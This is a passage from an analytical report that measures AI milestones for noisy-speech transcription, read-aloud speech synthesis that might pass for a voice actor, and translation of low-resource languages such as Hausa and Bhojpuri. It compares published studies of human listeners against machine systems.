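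### People and machines in the same noise

Researchers describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 dB they are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) is the test closest to the milestone's wording. It compared four recognizers with human listeners on English spoken by second-language speakers and mixed with noise. Only Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners. Its answers differed a lot from theirs, especially in louder noise, so it wasn't mishearing the same words. The noise was "speech-shaped", a steady hiss with the same balance of high and low frequencies as speech. This is easier to ignore than the noise in a pub, which rises and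 falls and contains other people's words.

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) used both kinds of noise. It compared native speakers of British English with large and small versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, using recordings of speech produced with and without a face mask. The listeners beat every system except the large Whisper, which beat them in every condition except pub noise. In pub noise it matched them, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. The sentences came without context and were hard to predict, which should have reduced the benefit of the English patterns Whisper had learned.

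The listeners and Whisper also made different mistakes. When the listeners missed part of a sentence, they tended to write a fragment. Whisper usually wrote a complete, grammatical sentence and filled the gap with something completely wrong.

Machines had a larger advantage in the experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues. They asked 20 people to transcribe recordings of about 11 seconds each, with noise between −2.5 and 10 dB. The listeners could pause and replay the audio, and marked any words they couldn't make out.

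| Listener or recognizer | WER without noise | WER with noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| Parakeet | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Whisper Base | 2.6% | 14.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% |

Careless typing can't explain much of the gap, because the people did well without noise and lost nine and a half points with it, while Parakeet lost two. But the participants came from "diverse backgrounds", and noise would have hurt any non-native English speakers among them more than native speakers. Patman and Chodroff's results suggest that this matters, since their native listeners beat the small Whisper Base, while these 20 people only tied with it. The real advantage over a typical native listener is therefore probably smaller than nine points, and in pub noise it may be zero.

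The results for Arabic are less favorable. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) mixed 20 commands and 20 questions with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Saudi listeners could replay each sentence as often as they liked before repeating it aloud. The table gives the overall error rates.

| Listeners | 10 dB | 5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
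| 20 people with normal hearing and sight | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 blind people | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 10 people with hearing loss, without their aids | 20% | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| Whisper | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |

On these figures, Whisper was one to five points worse than the typical listener. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 40 sentences that doesn't show they were equal. The figures for the loudest noise are also inconsistent. Aldholmi separately reports that listeners with normal hearing had error rates of 32% on commands and 18% on questions, which can't average to 40%. Whisper's rates were 25% and 20%. If these separate rates are correct, Whisper was slightly better than the listeners in the loudest noise, so we can't tell from this study which was ahead there.

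Hearing specialists use a different measure, the noise level at which a listener gets half the words right. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, found that the largest Whisper was "mildly hearing impaired" by this measure on unpredictable American English sentences. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* similarly places several modern recognizers between normal hearing and mild impairment. Machines compare somewhat less well with people in these results than in Patman and Chodroff's. The tests used different sentences and voices, and listeners usually miss half the words only in very loud noise, where people may lose less accuracy than machines do.

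### Echoes, distant microphones and overlapping voices

Most of these experiments add noise to a clean recording by computer. In a real pub, the speech also bounces off the walls before it reaches the microphone, and the noise comes from particular directions. Hoffner and colleagues simulated such rooms with German speech, and people still had an advantage of at least 5.9 dB. A person could recognize half the words with about four times as much noise power as Whisper could.

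Part of that lead comes from testing in German, for which Whisper needed 4.9 dB less noise than for American English. Hoffner and colleagues used this difference to estimate that Whisper could beat people with normal hearing in American English in a room without echoes. If the same correction applied in echoing rooms, the human lead there would shrink to about 1 dB. Another part of the lead may come from having two ears, which help people separate sounds from different directions, while Whisper uses a single channel of sound.

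Speech recognition is much less accurate with a distant microphone, even in ordinary meetings. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on meetings recorded with both headset microphones and a distant one. Its word error rate was 16.9% with the headsets and 36.4% with the distant microphone. The words and accents were the same, so the extra errors came from the distance, the room and the mixing of voices.

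The CHiME challenges, a series of speech recognition contests for researchers, concentrate on such problems. For the fifth and sixth contests, the organizers recorded four-person dinner parties in the participants' homes, with kitchen noise and frequent interruptions. Even on the sixth contest's recordings from microphones worn at the guests' ears, Whisper had an error rate of 25.5% and wav2vec 2.0 had one of 65.8%. The people who made the reference transcripts had plenty of time to listen to the recordings from the worn microphones. Their transcripts don't show how many errors a typical person would make when hearing the party once, or from a device across the room, so Whisper's rate could be better or worse than typical.

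*Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) compared people with machines on overlapping voices and other difficult audio. Nine volunteers solved 52% of the puzzles, with individual scores between 30% and 83%, while the best machine, an audio version of GPT-4o, solved 6.9%. This is weak evidence because many of the puzzles resembled audio CAPTCHAs, which people design to defeat machines, and most of the recognizers were small versions of Whisper. The paper also describes human performance as "near-perfect" in one place, which contradicts its own figures. Its account of what goes wrong is still plausible. With two voices at once, a recognizer often followed the louder one or switched between them, and it did much better on that task when a program separated the voices first.

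A person who knows which voice to follow probably still has an advantage over a speech recognizer without that information. Whether this advantage affects the milestone depends on what "noisy" means. Background chatter certainly counts, but two people talking over each other into the same microphone is arguably a different problem.

### Accents

Audits of speech recognizers consistently find large gaps between accents. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews. The average error rate was 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Two years later, Whisper's error rate was 16.2% on interviews from the archive that the Black speakers' interviews came from. The error rate for these speakers therefore fell by roughly half, though the two tests may not have used exactly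 the same interviews or scoring.

Whisper still transcribes some accents less accurately than others. *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (2025) cites a study by Graham and Roll that found Whisper more accurate for American and Canadian speakers than for British and Australian ones. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), Whisper had an error rate of 3.64% on a standard set of recordings and a higher rate on speakers from two parts of eastern Scotland. Accent may not explain all of that difference, since the standard recordings may have been in Whisper's training data, and the transcribers of the Scottish speech may have followed different conventions.

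*PAREDA* is one of the few tests to vary accent and noise together. The hosted Whisper had an error rate of 18.2% on its Australian speakers and 9.6% on its Indian speakers. White noise raised these rates to 22.5% and 14.7%, so it didn't widen the gap between the accents. Playing the speech at one and a half times its speed raised the Australian rate more than noise did, to 26.0%.

None of these audits compares machines with human listeners. An accent that is hard for a machine may also be hard for most people who don't share it. The 2024 test of second-language speech did make this comparison, and Whisper kept up with the listeners. Showing that this holds across "a variety of accents" would require similar tests with Scottish, Nigerian and Indian speakers.

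### The argument that parity is an illusion

A critic of Levermore's scoring cited Ian Beaver's AI Magazine column *Is AI at human parity yet?* (2022). Beaver had noticed that automatic notes of his video meetings ranged from "very good to unusable", depending on the speaker, the terminology and the surroundings. He called Microsoft's 2016 claim of human parity "an uncashed check" for many users. He argued that success on one benchmark doesn't amount to human parity in general, because benchmarks omit many speakers and settings and WER treats every word as equally important.

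This is a correct objection to the telephone claims. Beaver also reports that people at Microsoft acknowledged the limits of their result when they presented it. The column is less convincing as an argument that machines do worse than a typical human, because it gives almost no human error rates. It cites machine error rates of 14–18% for five commercial services on podcasts in 2020, 10–14% for cloud services on YouTube clips in 2022, and 32–59% on second-language speakers in a study of Swedish speech. These figures don't show whether a typical listener would have done better on all of this speech or only on some of it.

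His highest figures, 78–89%, are for people with disordered speech. For these he cites a 2021 study by Green and colleagues, subtitled *Personalized Models Outperforming Human Listeners on Short Phrases*. The result shows that a machine's error rate can be misleading without a human rate for comparison. But those models were trained on each speaker's voice, so a general recognizer might not outperform human listeners.

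Beaver invites readers to join a call with several second-language speakers, turn on live transcription and compare it with their own understanding. This is a good test of whether the product is useful, but it favors the reader, who may know the speakers' voices and the topic, and who can follow a discussion without catching every word. To test the milestone, one would ask a stranger to transcribe the recording.

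He was also writing about products from 2022 and earlier, and doesn't discuss Whisper. His complaint that nobody had tested recognizers fairly outside the benchmarks was reasonable at the time. The comparisons in noise have since partly answered it, though less for accents and hardly at all for crowded rooms.

### When machines met the milestone

On the lenient reading, machines met the transcription milestone in 2022 or 2023. The version of Whisper that tied with native British listeners in pub noise came out in November 2023, and a paper published three months later showed that Whisper transcribed second-language speech in noise about as well as listeners did. A lab that had the system in November 2023 could have started building it within the previous year, which makes late 2022 the earliest date. By then, the first Whisper was already nearly as accurate as professional transcribers on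 ordinary recordings, and the later versions did not require a new kind of network.

The best reason to prefer a later date is that a noisy environment arguably means a real room with echoes, where people still transcribed speech better than machines in 2025. The strength of this reason depends partly on whether the typical human is sitting in the room or listening to the same single-microphone recording as the machine. The word "transcribe" suggests a recording, and people's remaining lead on such recordings in English is probably small.

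On the strict reading, the milestone remains unmet, and the earliest it could be met is the end of 2026. Each published test covers part of the milestone's wording, but none combines many accents and real noise with enough typical listeners. Such a test would be much cheaper than the equivalent for translation because it needs no bilingual participants.

The aggregate forecast from 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by spring 2024, so on the lenient reading machines reached the milestone between a few months and two years early. The median fixed-probabilities respondent expected a 50% chance by 2026 and would have been moderately surprised by the lenient date. If machines don't pass a strict test until 2030, that will be later than both 50% dates but well before 2036, the median date for a 90% chance.

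## Reading text aloud so that an expert cannot tell it from a voice actor

People who hear a single sentence often can't tell a real person's voice from a machine's copy of it. The read-aloud milestone is stricter because the listener must be an expert and the machine must pass for a voice actor. No published test seems to have combined a leading system, professional actors and expert listeners. Judging whether the milestone has been met therefore depends on how far results from ordinary listeners apply to experts.

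### From text to sound

A written sentence leaves out much of what a speaker has to supply, including pronunciation, timing and emphasis. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) explains that most established commercial systems fill in this information in three steps. Simon King, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, has led the Blizzard Challenge, an annual evaluation of speech synthesis, since 2007.

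The first step, the front end, spells out the text as a person would say it, so "Dr Reed paid £1.99 for the apples" becomes "Doctor Reed paid one pound ninety nine for the apples". Many front ends then convert the words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. To do this, a system has to choose between the two pronunciations of "read", or decide whether to say an abbreviation as a word or as a string of letters.

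The second step, the acoustic model, predicts how the sentence should sound. It might make the vowel in "paid" last 0.15 seconds and raise the pitch on "one". Its output is often a spectrogram, a grid of numbers for the speech's energy in each frequency band at each moment. In Google's Tacotron 2, each second of speech becomes 80 columns of 80 numbers.

In the third step, a waveform generator turns the spectrogram into the tens of thousands of air-pressure values per second that a loudspeaker needs. The spectrogram doesn't fully determine these values, so the generator has to fill in fine detail. Mistakes in that detail can make a voice buzz or sound muffled even if the timing and emphasis are perfect.

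The acoustic model's task is the hardest, because people can read the same sentence in many ways. In King's example, "I like apples", a speaker might stress any of the three words, but a system that learns the average of those readings produces one that no person would give. Newer systems instead pick one plausible reading at random, with likelier readings picked more often, which makes the speech sound more natural but less predictable.

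### What each new system fixed

In early 2016 the best speech synthesizers either joined pieces of recorded speech or computed the sound from a small set of parameters. Joined recordings could sound real until the listener heard a join, while computed speech was smoother but often buzzed.

WaveNet, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in September 2016, mainly improved the waveform. It generated speech one air-pressure value at a time, 16,000 for each second of audio, and based each value on those before it. This removed the seams and most of the buzz. WaveNet was very slow and still depended on older software for the phonemes, timing and pitch.

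Tacotron 2 followed in December 2017. Much like a translation system, it used an encoder, a decoder and attention to convert letters directly into a spectrogram. A version of WaveNet then converted the spectrogram into sound. Engineers no longer had to specify timing and pitch separately, but the developers still judged 23 of the 100 sentences they checked to have unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch.

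Systems like Tacotron 2 had two further weaknesses. Their attention mechanism could skip or repeat words, and engineers trained the acoustic model and the waveform generator separately, so errors in the spectrogram could degrade the generator's output. *NaturalSpeech* (2022), from Microsoft, describes a system that avoids skips and repeats by predicting a duration for every phoneme. The developers also trained it as a whole, from phonemes to waveform.

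All these systems learned a voice from many hours of recordings, but Microsoft's VALL-E, released as research in January 2023, could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. It used a neural audio codec, a network that compresses speech into codes from a fixed list and can turn the codes back into sound. Each second of speech becomes 75 groups of eight codes. A language model takes the text and the codes of the sample, and predicts codes that continue in the same voice. Microsoft trained the model on 60,000 hours of audiobook recordings from thousands of speakers.

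VALL-E had some of the faults of language models, including a tendency to get stuck in loops. VALL-E 2, from 2024, changed how the model chooses the next code when its recent output is repetitive. It also predicted codes in groups, which shortened the sequences.

The systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly extend these ideas. Some are language models that predict audio codes. Others, such as F5-TTS, use flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into a spectrogram. King reports that current systems sound very natural but are less stable than older ones, and that their behavior probably depends more on the training data than on the type of model.

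### Three ways to ask listeners

The usual test of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the score is the average of their ratings. In a comparative test (CMOS), they hear two recordings and rate one relative to the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for speech synthesizers, recommends comparative tests for small differences, because ratings of single recordings may saturate, with good systems all scoring near the top of the scale.

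A forced-choice test is closest to the milestone. The listener hears a person and a machine read the same text and has to say which is the person. Suppose an expert does this 100 times and is right 60 times. If she were guessing, the probability of 60 or more correct answers would be

P = (1/2¹⁰⁰) × Σₖ₌₆₀¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) ≈ 0.028

or about 3%, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* answers right. (A result at least this far from 50 in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.) She can therefore probably tell the difference, though poorly. The 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so with more pairs she might turn out to be barely better than chance or right more than two times in three.

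Listeners may be able to tell two voices apart even when the comparative score is zero. Suppose an expert hears a difference in all 100 pairs. She gives the machine +1 in half because it is clearer and −1 in the other half because it is less lively. The average is zero, although she could have identified the machine every time.

### The claims of human-level quality

The table shows the developers' own results for four systems. Negative numbers in the last column mean that listeners preferred the human recording.

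| System | Machine's MOS | Recording's MOS | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet (2016) | 4.21 | 4.55 | – |
| Tacotron 2 (2017) | 4.53 | 4.58 | −0.27 |
| NaturalSpeech (2022) | 4.56 | 4.58 | −0.01 |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023), one reader | – | – | +0.28 |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023), many speakers | – | – | −0.02 |

In direct comparisons, listeners had a small but clear preference for recordings of a professional speaker over Tacotron 2, which had learned that speaker's voice. Opinion scores can hide such a difference when they saturate. Tacotron 2's score was only 0.05 below that of the recordings, and many people took this to mean that machines had caught up.

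The NaturalSpeech team tested 50 utterances with 20 judges each and found no significant difference between synthetic and recorded speech on either measure, which met their own definition of human-level quality. The opinion scores have margins of ±0.13 points, so a small real difference is possible. The voice came from LJSpeech, a collection of short clips in which a single volunteer reads nonfiction books. NaturalSpeech therefore matched a competent amateur on clips of about ten seconds or less.

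Li and colleagues reported that listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 to the same volunteer by 0.28 points. LJSpeech's clips are fragments of longer readings, and the developers suggest that a tone that was right for the whole chapter can sound strange in isolation, while the machine reads each fragment as a separate utterance. The machine's advantage disappeared on VCTK, a database in which 110 people read unconnected sentences. A reliable preference for the machine is still evidence that listeners could hear a difference.

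In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity for VALL-E 2, using LibriSpeech's audiobook clips and VCTK. This was more impressive than matching one familiar voice, because the system was given only a few seconds of each speaker's voice. As before, the clips were short and most of the speakers were not professionals.

These tests share some weaknesses. Developers usually recruit ordinary listeners, often through crowdsourcing sites, and do not control what equipment they use or where they listen. The listeners hear isolated sentences, so they have little chance to notice when a voice ends every sentence the same way. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which tests voices in telephone scams, makes a similar criticism of perception research, saying that most earlier studies used short clips of neutral or scripted sentences without context.

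The instructions can also tell listeners to ignore what an actor is good at. In *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025), listeners had to ignore timbre, emotion and prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech) when they rated naturalness. The researchers tested expressiveness separately, so this was a reasonable way to isolate audio quality. But under those instructions, a system could get a perfect score for naturalness even if it read a text with the wrong emotion and prosody.

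### People judging cloned voices

Since 2024, researchers worried about fraud have asked listeners directly whether a person or a machine produced a voice, typically after playing them one clip. These tests are usually larger and more independent than developers' tests.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, recorded 220 Americans and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Their 300 listeners heard clips averaging about five seconds. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from VCTK, with about four minutes of recordings per speaker. They also made "generic" voices that didn't imitate a particular person. They ran three experiments in October 2024, each with 50 British listeners.

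The largest study is *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* by Müller and Choong (2026). It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with speech from 138 systems. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and whose products are among those in the test.)

The last column of the table gives the accuracy that the other figures imply when half the clips are real.

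| Test | Real voices judged real | Machine voices judged to be machines | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 42% | 52% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in a test with generic voices | 72% | 30% | 51% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 81% | 59% | 70% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64% | 61% | 63% |

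The middle columns reflect both how well people hear the difference and how suspicious they are. Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 version of the game. Accuracy on machine voices had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2% across all systems, but accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1% as people became more inclined to call a voice fake.

Researchers separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). If *H* is the share of human voices that listeners call human and *F* is the share of machine voices that they call human,

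d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A listener who can't hear any difference has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are. For the clones in the first experiment by Lavan and colleagues, z(62%) − z(58%) is about 0.10. This matches the average they report, which was not significantly different from zero. In the experiment that included generic voices, the average was 0.13, which was significant but tiny. Pooling the figures from Barrington and colleagues gives a d′ of about 0.7.

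With d′, we can estimate how people would have done if they had heard the human and the machine side by side. For a listener without a bias toward either position, standard theory gives

accuracy in pairs = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a share. A d′ of 0.13 becomes 54% and a d′ of 0.7 becomes about 69%. Judging one clip at a time is harder than comparing two, so single-clip tests make machines look slightly more convincing than they would in a forced-choice test.

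The two studies of ElevenLabs clones probably disagree because the researchers prepared the recordings differently. Barrington and colleagues used people's own recordings, often of spontaneous answers. The six clips that every listener identified correctly were all real, five of them were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and "um"s. Lavan and colleagues used sentences read aloud and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and the machine versions. They also regenerated any machine sentences that had obvious faults.

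The cleaning may have made real people sound slightly less real. But an edited studio recording is a better comparison for this milestone than casual speech, because a voice actor's finished recording has no "um"s either. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The 57% figure is more relevant because the milestone involves reading a script.

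The experiments by Lavan and colleagues also show why it is risky to compare scores from different tests. Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic, but only 62% when they were clones. Similarly, a synthesizer that scores 4.5 in one test may not be better than one that scores 4.2 in another, if the second test included better competing voices.

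### What an expert might hear

Phoneticians and audio engineers would probably do better than the ordinary listeners in these studies, but nobody seems to have published a good test of them on current systems.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a study of Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, uses the right kind of test for the milestone, a forced choice between a real recording of a meeting and a synthetic version of the same words. However, the researchers deliberately chose three entry-level annotators so that familiarity with the flaws of synthetic speech would not bias the results. An expert listener, in the survey's sense, is someone who has that familiarity.

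The available evidence on expertise is indirect. In the game run by Müller and Choong, people who gave themselves the highest rating for computer skills had a median accuracy of 72%, against about 67% for everybody else. Computer skills are not audio training, so this shows little about how well trained listeners would do. Practice with immediate feedback helped somewhat. Accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15, and it stopped rising after about 20.

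In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training helps listeners detect cloned voices. Thirty native Mandarin speakers judged whether sentences came from three human speakers or their clones, before and after 12 minutes of listening to labeled examples. For the better clones, sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.27 to 0.34, equivalent to going from about 55% to 57% correct for an unbiased listener. For the worse clones, it rose from 0.51 to 0.76. Neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

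In brain recordings made before the training, Yang and colleagues found no significant differences in how listeners' brains tracked the human and machine voices. In recordings made afterwards, they found differences from about a twentieth of a second onward. Listeners may have started to register a difference that they couldn't yet use to tell the voices apart. This is some reason to expect more from a person with ten years of training than from one with 12 minutes, but we can't infer how much more.

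*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists clues an expert could plausibly use: pitch, pauses, breaths and the small burst of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". When Barrington and colleagues asked listeners how they had decided, the best fifth mentioned speech pace more often than the worst fifth, who relied more on breathing. Breathing was a good clue before many speech systems began to generate breath sounds.

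If the expert is allowed to use software, machines are still some way from meeting this milestone. Müller and Choong's detection program was right 94.5% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on four of the ten groups of systems. Yang and colleagues found that human speech and the better clones differed measurably in how fast the loudness rises and falls, even though people could barely hear any difference.

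However, the phrase "an expert listener" in the question suggests that the expert has to judge by ear. Good headphones, a quiet room and unlimited replays seem fair. Spectrograms are a borderline case, since phoneticians routinely use them. Requiring the recording to pass an automatic detector would be a different and much harder test, because the detector checks for any statistical trace of a machine. Detectors also make mistakes. Müller and Choong's detector was right only 84% of the time on speech from language models that produce audio codes, and King notes that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

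### Passing for an actor

A cloned voice that people mistake for a person may still read less well than a voice actor. Barrington and colleagues cloned people from a recruitment website, and most of VCTK's speakers are young adults without any obvious training as readers. If a speaker reads flatly, the clone can read just as flatly and still be convincing. An actor varies pace and emphasis with the meaning, and gives each character a recognizable voice. The hardest test would be to clone a good actor and have the clone perform the same script as the actor.

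A machine may pass more easily for a professional voice actor reading a plain paragraph than for a tired amateur. Actors record in studios, speak clearly and rarely stumble, so their recordings lack the accidental noises that revealed Barrington and colleagues' real speakers as human. Developers have also traditionally trained commercial synthesizers on the same kind of recording.

In a 2024 study by Groh and colleagues, people found it harder to identify faked political speeches when the voice was synthetic than when it was a voice actor's. The actor was imitating a well-known politician, so listeners could notice that the voice was wrong. The result shows that software is better than this actor at impersonation, but it isn't evidence about whether software or an actor reads aloud better.

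The closest comparison with a professional comes from commercial radio. Radio Ink's *Study: Majority of Radio Listeners Unbothered By AI Voices On-Air* reports a test in which 1,326 weekly listeners heard either the voice actor Neil Wilson or a synthetic voice read two short station announcements. Ratings for trust, energy and likability were nearly identical. However, each person heard only one version, so nobody could compare the voices directly, and the listeners weren't experts. Radio promotions also call for a narrow, predictably enthusiastic style, but they are real professional work.

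Audiobooks would be a better test because the reader has to interpret the text. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) used clips from audiobooks and interviews in Spanish and Japanese. Its 54 native listeners correctly told real voices from fake ones 59% of the time across all the clips, and did better in their own language. They relied heavily on intonation, rhythm and sounds such as breathing. Their accuracy was close to the figures for ordinary English sentences, which suggests that machines have some chance of passing as human narrators in short clips.

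Longer stretches of fiction are harder. Suppose a character says "I thought you'd left." The line might express relief, disappointment or suspicion, and the only clue may be something that happened two chapters earlier. A system that reads a paragraph at a time can sound human but give the line the wrong emotion. A director who has read the book will notice the mistake immediately, though an ordinary listener who hears only that sentence can't.

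### How long is a passage?

The survey did not specify how long the passage should be, though a single sentence is hardly long enough to count and a whole novel is clearly too long. Length matters because a listener who hears almost no difference in each sentence can still gather evidence over many sentences.

Suppose an expert gets as little information from each sentence as ordinary listeners got from the clones in Lavan and colleagues' last experiment, a d′ of 0.13. If the clues in different sentences are independent and the expert combines them perfectly, the d′ for *n* sentences is

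d′ₙ = 0.13 × √n

| Length | Expert's accuracy when comparing an actor and a machine |
|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 54% |
| 10 sentences | 61% |
| 50 sentences | 74% |
| 200 sentences | 90% |

Real people don't combine evidence perfectly, and a second example of the same flaw adds less information than the first, so these figures are too high for the assumed d′. But some flaws that make the machine easier to identify, such as repetitive intonation or a character whose accent drifts, appear only in longer recordings. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately, although the longer clips were also more often unscripted, so the two effects are hard to separate.

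Rare failures matter more in long recordings. If a system makes an obvious mistake in one of every 200 sentences on average, it will read a ten-sentence passage without a mistake 95% of the time, but a 200-sentence passage only 37% of the time. A developer can catch some mistakes automatically by running a speech recognizer on the recording and regenerating any sentence with missing or extra words. This check won't catch sentences read in the wrong tone, such as a detective sounding cheerful about finding a body.

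Reading a few paragraphs of ordinary prose seems enough to meet the milestone as AI Impacts worded it. The question doesn't mention drama, dialogue or a whole book, and voice actors' work includes reading plain text, for example in training videos and museum guides. Anyone who thinks "voice actor" implies acting will also want a scene from a novel, which is much harder.

### Dating the milestone

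Under the strict interpretation, machines have not met the read-aloud milestone, and the earliest they could meet it is the end of 2026. A suitable test would ask experts to identify the machine in pairs of recordings of the same passage, one by a professional actor and one by a machine. It would need several actors and enough pairs to show that the experts' accuracy was very close to 50%. The test would be fairly cheap, since a dozen sound engineers could each judge a hundred pairs of short passages within a few days.

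The most likely date on the lenient reading is 2025 or 2026, but only for a short passage of ordinary prose. By October 2024, ordinary British listeners could barely distinguish real speakers from clones that a cheap public service had made from four minutes of audio. Within a year, a leading lab could do much more by recording actors for hundreds of hours, training a system to read one style of text, and keeping the best of many versions of each sentence. Practice and training also help listeners only modestly, which is some reason to think that experts would have only a small advantage over ordinary listeners on such material.

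This verdict is less certain than the lenient ones for translation and transcription because I inferred the expert's judgment instead of observing it. The main evidence against it is Müller and Choong's finding that ordinary players still identified commercial systems 61% of the time in 2026. If ordinary people can hear a difference, experts can too. But the players compared voices and recordings from many sources, and the 61% average includes systems that weren't the best available. On either reading, I don't think the public evidence supports a date yet for a long, expressive performance.

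The aggregate forecast in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey reached a 50% chance after nine years, in 2025, the first year of the lenient range. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 24 people who answered in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a median of ten years, or 2026, for an even chance. The middle half of their answers ran from five years to about eleven. Levermore found that the fixed-years framing gave the same forecast for reading aloud, which was not true of most of the tasks he checked.

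The lenient date is therefore close to the forecast. Respondents' median date for a 90% chance was 2031 in Levermore's table and 2032 in *Forecasting AI Progress*. If experts can still tell the machine from a voice actor after those dates by listening to a few paragraphs of plain prose, the typical respondent was too optimistic.

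## Human quality in low-resource languages

The translation milestone covers "most popular languages", and some widely spoken languages, such as Hausa and Bhojpuri, are low-resource, meaning that little text or recorded speech is available for training. Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria and southern Niger, has about 90 million speakers, including second-language speakers. Bhojpuri, from northern India and Nepal, has more than 50 million. If the milestone includes them, evidence that machines met it in 2024 or 2025 must cover languages that translation contests rarely test.

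### Speakers, data and products

A language's popularity can mean how many people speak it, how much text exists in it, or whether translation products offer it. These measures correlate less closely than one might expect. The speaker numbers in the table are rough.

| Language | Speakers | Translated text for training | In Google Translate in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | over 10 million | Plentiful | Yes |
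| Icelandic | under half a million | Moderate | Yes |
| Hausa | about 90 million | Little | Yes |
| Bhojpuri | over 50 million | Little | No (added in 2022) |

There is no natural cutoff for how much translated text a language needs. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Meta system for 1,600 languages, defines a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million pieces of translated text, most of them single sentences. It defines a language as extremely low-resource if it has fewer than about 40,000, roughly a Bible plus one other source. In the report's experiments, translation quality changed noticeably at both thresholds.

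The amount of speech data for a language can be even further out of proportion to its number of speakers. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), on Meta's speech recognizer for more than 1,600 languages, classifies each language as high-, medium- or low-resource. It lists Gusii, which over two million Kenyans speak, as low-resource and Guanano, an Amazonian language with perhaps two thousand speakers, as medium-resource.

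A language accumulates text when schools, publishers and governments use it, and many Bhojpuri speakers write in Hindi. Official status matters too. *IndicTrans2* (2023) describes a translation system for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The list includes Bodo, which has under two million speakers, but not Bhojpuri.

### Does the milestone include them?

The argument for leaving out low-resource languages is that AI Impacts asked about popular languages and low-resource languages are unpopular, so failure in one can't count against a machine. A further premise is that "most" allows for exceptions. If these premises hold, nobody would need to check Hausa before declaring the milestone met.

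The first premise is clearly right. The second is true of nearly all of the world's 7,000 or so languages, but it is false of Hausa and Bhojpuri if popularity means number of speakers. AI Impacts thought Czech popular enough to name in the question, and Hausa has several times as many speakers. Measuring popularity by users of translation software would favor Czech, but Google already offered Hausa in 2016.

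So the argument depends mostly on the third premise. That premise holds if "most popular languages" means a majority of the popular ones, which is the more natural reading without "the". If the phrase means the languages at the top of the list, it allows no exceptions, and Hausa ranks high enough to matter.

AI Impacts gave Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult languages. These are hard because of their grammar or writing, but all three have plenty of text. AI Impacts also asked about scarce data separately, in the bilingual-document and subtitle milestones. This suggests that it didn't intend the translation question as a test of learning from little data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the bilingual-document milestone involves a language known from one document, which is a far more extreme case than Hausa.

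The usual reply is that a claim of human-level translation misleads people if it leaves these languages out. Alastruey and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of people use one of the 200 biggest languages as a first or second language. The other 12% come to

0.12 × 8 billion ≈ 960 million people

and many speakers of the 200 languages are also poorly served. A Hausa speaker who reads that machines now translate as well as people would reasonably expect this to include Hausa. That is a good objection to the headline, and it applies to the abstract of the 2016 survey paper, which mentions no exceptions. It is a weaker objection to scoring the milestone by the words that respondents actually saw.

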